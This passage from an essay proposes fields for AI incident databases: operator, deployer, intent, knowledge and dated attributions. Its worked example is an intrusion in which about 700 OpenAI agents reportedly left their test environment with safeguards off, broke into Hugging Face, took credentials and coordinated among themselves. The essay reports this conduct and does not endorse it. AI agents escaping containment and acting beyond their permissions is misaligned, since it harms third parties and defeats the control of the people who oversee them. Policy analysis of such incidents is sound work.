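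The OECD has also proposed a common reporting framework, which could stop countries from collecting incompatible records. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. This is broad enough to include an extortionist, the Grok images and the OpenAI agents, and it applies even if no one has identified an actor or shown intent. A shared format should likewise let people report the harm first and add the actor later.

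Kumar and colleagues come closest to a format for recording incidents that involve agents. They require information on the agent's role, its autonomy, what it could do, how the incident began and what happened to any safeguards, with values marked as missing where the sources don't provide them. They judge autonomy by what the agent did in the incident rather than by what its maker advertised. Their core fields cover how an agent failed much better than who was running it.

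### A record with room for uncertainty

A better record can combine these proposals with threat analysts' practice of separating a cluster of related activity from the actor behind it. It should begin with the observed behavior, then identify the model, the harness and how autonomously the agent acted. Any of these details can be marked unknown while the others are filled in.

Incident databases should have separate fields for the developer, the deployer (the party that made the model available) and the operator (the party that used it). The AI Incident Database's "deployer" field combines the last two, since it covers both companies that offer AI and criminals who use it. In the Storm-2139 case, OpenAI developed the image models, Microsoft deployed them on Azure, and someone used a stolen key to generate the images. Listing both Microsoft and that person as deployers would hide the fact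 that Microsoft offered the models and the other person misused them.

The field for the operator's intent needs to distinguish "none found" from "unknown". "Unknown" should mean that nobody has examined evidence that could settle the question. "None found" should mean that somebody has, and the entry should name them and list what they examined. Otherwise a company could get a "none found" entry by not investigating. Unit 42 already tags clusters whose motive is unknown, but the tag doesn't distinguish a motive nobody has found yet from an incident that had none.

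Incident databases should record what the operator knew separately from what it intended. OpenAI didn't order the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. A single field for intent would either leave out those warning signs or make them look like evidence of a plan.

Each attribution should have its own entry that records its source, date, confidence and evidence, and whether it applies to the machine or account, the operator, or the answerable party. Governments' public attributions offer a precedent. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, lists evidence, details of the actor and an estimate of probability among the elements that states can include. Editors should add a new attribution below the old one rather than overwrite it, because otherwise nobody could tell later whether people had reason to believe the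 old one at the time.

Editors should keep outside labels in quotation marks as aliases and note who used them. One record could then list "Scattered Spider (FBI)" and "0ktapus (Group-IB)" without implying that the names are equivalent. A shared alias should not be enough to link two records, because such links would recreate the chains of bad aliases that Roa and colleagues found.

Incident databases should state the reason for each link between incidents, such as "same payment address", "same harness" or "described in the same report". The AI Incident Database's page on the Hugging Face intrusion links to a September case in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted users' images on outside sites. The only explanation on the page is that editors selected the case as similar. A label such as "same operator, different behavior" would keep readers from assuming that the cases were connected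 in some other way.

### The Hugging Face intrusion on three dates

Filled in for July 16, July 21 and November 16, the main fields would look like this.

| Field | July 16 | July 21 | November 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behavior | Intruder entered through a malicious dataset and took credentials | Agents left OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part, many coordinating on a message board |
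| Model | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | Internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Harness | Apparently one for security research | OpenAI's test setup, with some safeguards off | Unchanged |
| Autonomy | Full, according to Hugging Face | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Operator | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Unknown | OpenAI, for internal tests | Unchanged |
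| Operator's intent to attack | Unknown | None found, by OpenAI's own account | None found by outside reviewers |
| Operator's knowledge | Unknown | Unknown | Some staff had seen agents get online without permission since May |
| Outside labels | None | None | "Rogue" agent (news outlets); "automated agent collective" (OpenAI) |
| Links | None | None | May activity: same operator and victim, no evidence of a common plan |

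By November, the list of attributions would have four entries.

| Source and date | Attribution and level | Confidence or status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | An autonomous agent system (machine) | No level stated | More than 17,000 logged events, held by the company |
| OpenAI, July 21 | Its own models (machine) and itself (operator) | Admission | Internal logs |
| Outside reviewers, by September | About 700 agents (machine) | The count depends partly on analysis by one of the models | Instructions and transcripts that OpenAI let them examine |
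| California, November 16 | OpenAI (answerable party) | Allegation, no ruling | Complaint, which draws partly on OpenAI's statements |

On July 16, this record would correctly have contained little about the actor. Hugging Face was also still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. If a database had required editors to choose between a malicious actor and a system failure, they would probably have chosen the first, then had to reclassify the case five days later. If they had entered "unknown" for intent, they could have updated the record without reversing a judgement.

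The entry for July 21 shows why a database should keep the source next to each value. The only source for "none found" then was the company with the most to lose. On July 29, OpenAI said it was also working with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. The later review by outside researchers was more independent, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the reviewers spent six days on site. Each of these sources could support the same "none found", but they deserve different amounts of trust.

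The explanation of the agents' behavior changed separately from the attribution. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the case mainly as a security issue, but had since concluded that the models were resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Editors could add this to the record without changing the operator field, since the operator was OpenAI under either explanation.

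By November 16, nobody seriously disputed who the operator was, but California and OpenAI still disagreed about how much responsibility the company bore for the attack. A single "responsible party" field would make OpenAI's admission and California's allegation look equally certain.

### Objections

Editors may object that they don't have time to fill in the new fields. If the fields take 20 minutes per record, going back over 1,600 records would take one person about 530 hours, or roughly 13 working weeks. Many fields might also stay empty, because the sources often don't have the information. Kumar and colleagues found nothing about how safeguards had performed for 390 of their 487 records, and they could not fill in the agents' access to tools for any of them.

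That is a good argument against making every field compulsory. A new record could require only the behavior, a source, a date and at least one value for the operator, which may be "unknown". Editors would fill in the attribution fields only when somebody has attributed the incident, and could leave old records alone unless they contain a placeholder or an invented actor name. Software could draft the entries, and the registry's rule requiring a quotation would let a program check whether the quoted words appear in the source. A person would still need to check that the words support the claim, since a title like the OECD's for GTG-1002 can quote an accusation accurately but omit the doubt around it.

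Privacy is a more serious problem. An agent's logs may contain its user's emails, passwords and medical questions, along with information about people who never used it. A public database shouldn't publish those logs, but it could state that they exist, who holds them and when the holder plans to delete them, so that investigators know whom to ask and by when. Some risk would remain, because thieves and intrusive governments could also get logs kept for investigators. Holders should therefore delete logs after a fixed period and keep only the sessions in a reported incident for longer.

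Victims need privacy too. The AI Incident Database has an entity page for the wife of a Hong Kong pro-democracy activist and lists her among those harmed by a campaign involving sexual deepfakes. The database doesn't give her name, but the page's title identifies her. "A relative of an activist" would have been enough for research. Editors could identify only victims who have spoken publicly or agreed to be identified.

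Recording accusations creates a risk of defamation, and attributing them to a source doesn't always protect the database. In England, for example, repeating somebody else's libel can itself be libelous. No verdict has yet been reported for the four people Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case, and employers can find an accusation in a searchable database years after newspapers stop covering it. Entries should therefore distinguish between accusations, criminal charges, admissions and court findings. Databases should not name private individuals until there is at least a charge or an admission, even if others have published their names.

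Leaving out a suspect's name will sometimes make the record less useful, since researchers won't be able to use it to link two incidents. Editors could use a neutral identifier, such as "Person A", across the records when the evidence for a link is good. They should also let people contest an entry. If an accusation against a private person is discredited, removing their name is better than leaving it crossed out. Withdrawn attributions to companies, governments or labels can stay visible, because readers need them to understand older reports.

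Defenders who search for names like APT42 may not want to read through a dozen fields. They could still search by name if the database quoted the aliases each source used. A search for "Scattered Spider" would return every incident for which a source used the name and show whether that source was the FBI, a security company or a reporter. Defenders would lose the page that presents all those incidents as the work of one group, which can save an analyst hours when the group is well documented. Editors could still create such a page when an attribution has strong evidence, provided that it shows who defined the group and which incidents are in dispute.
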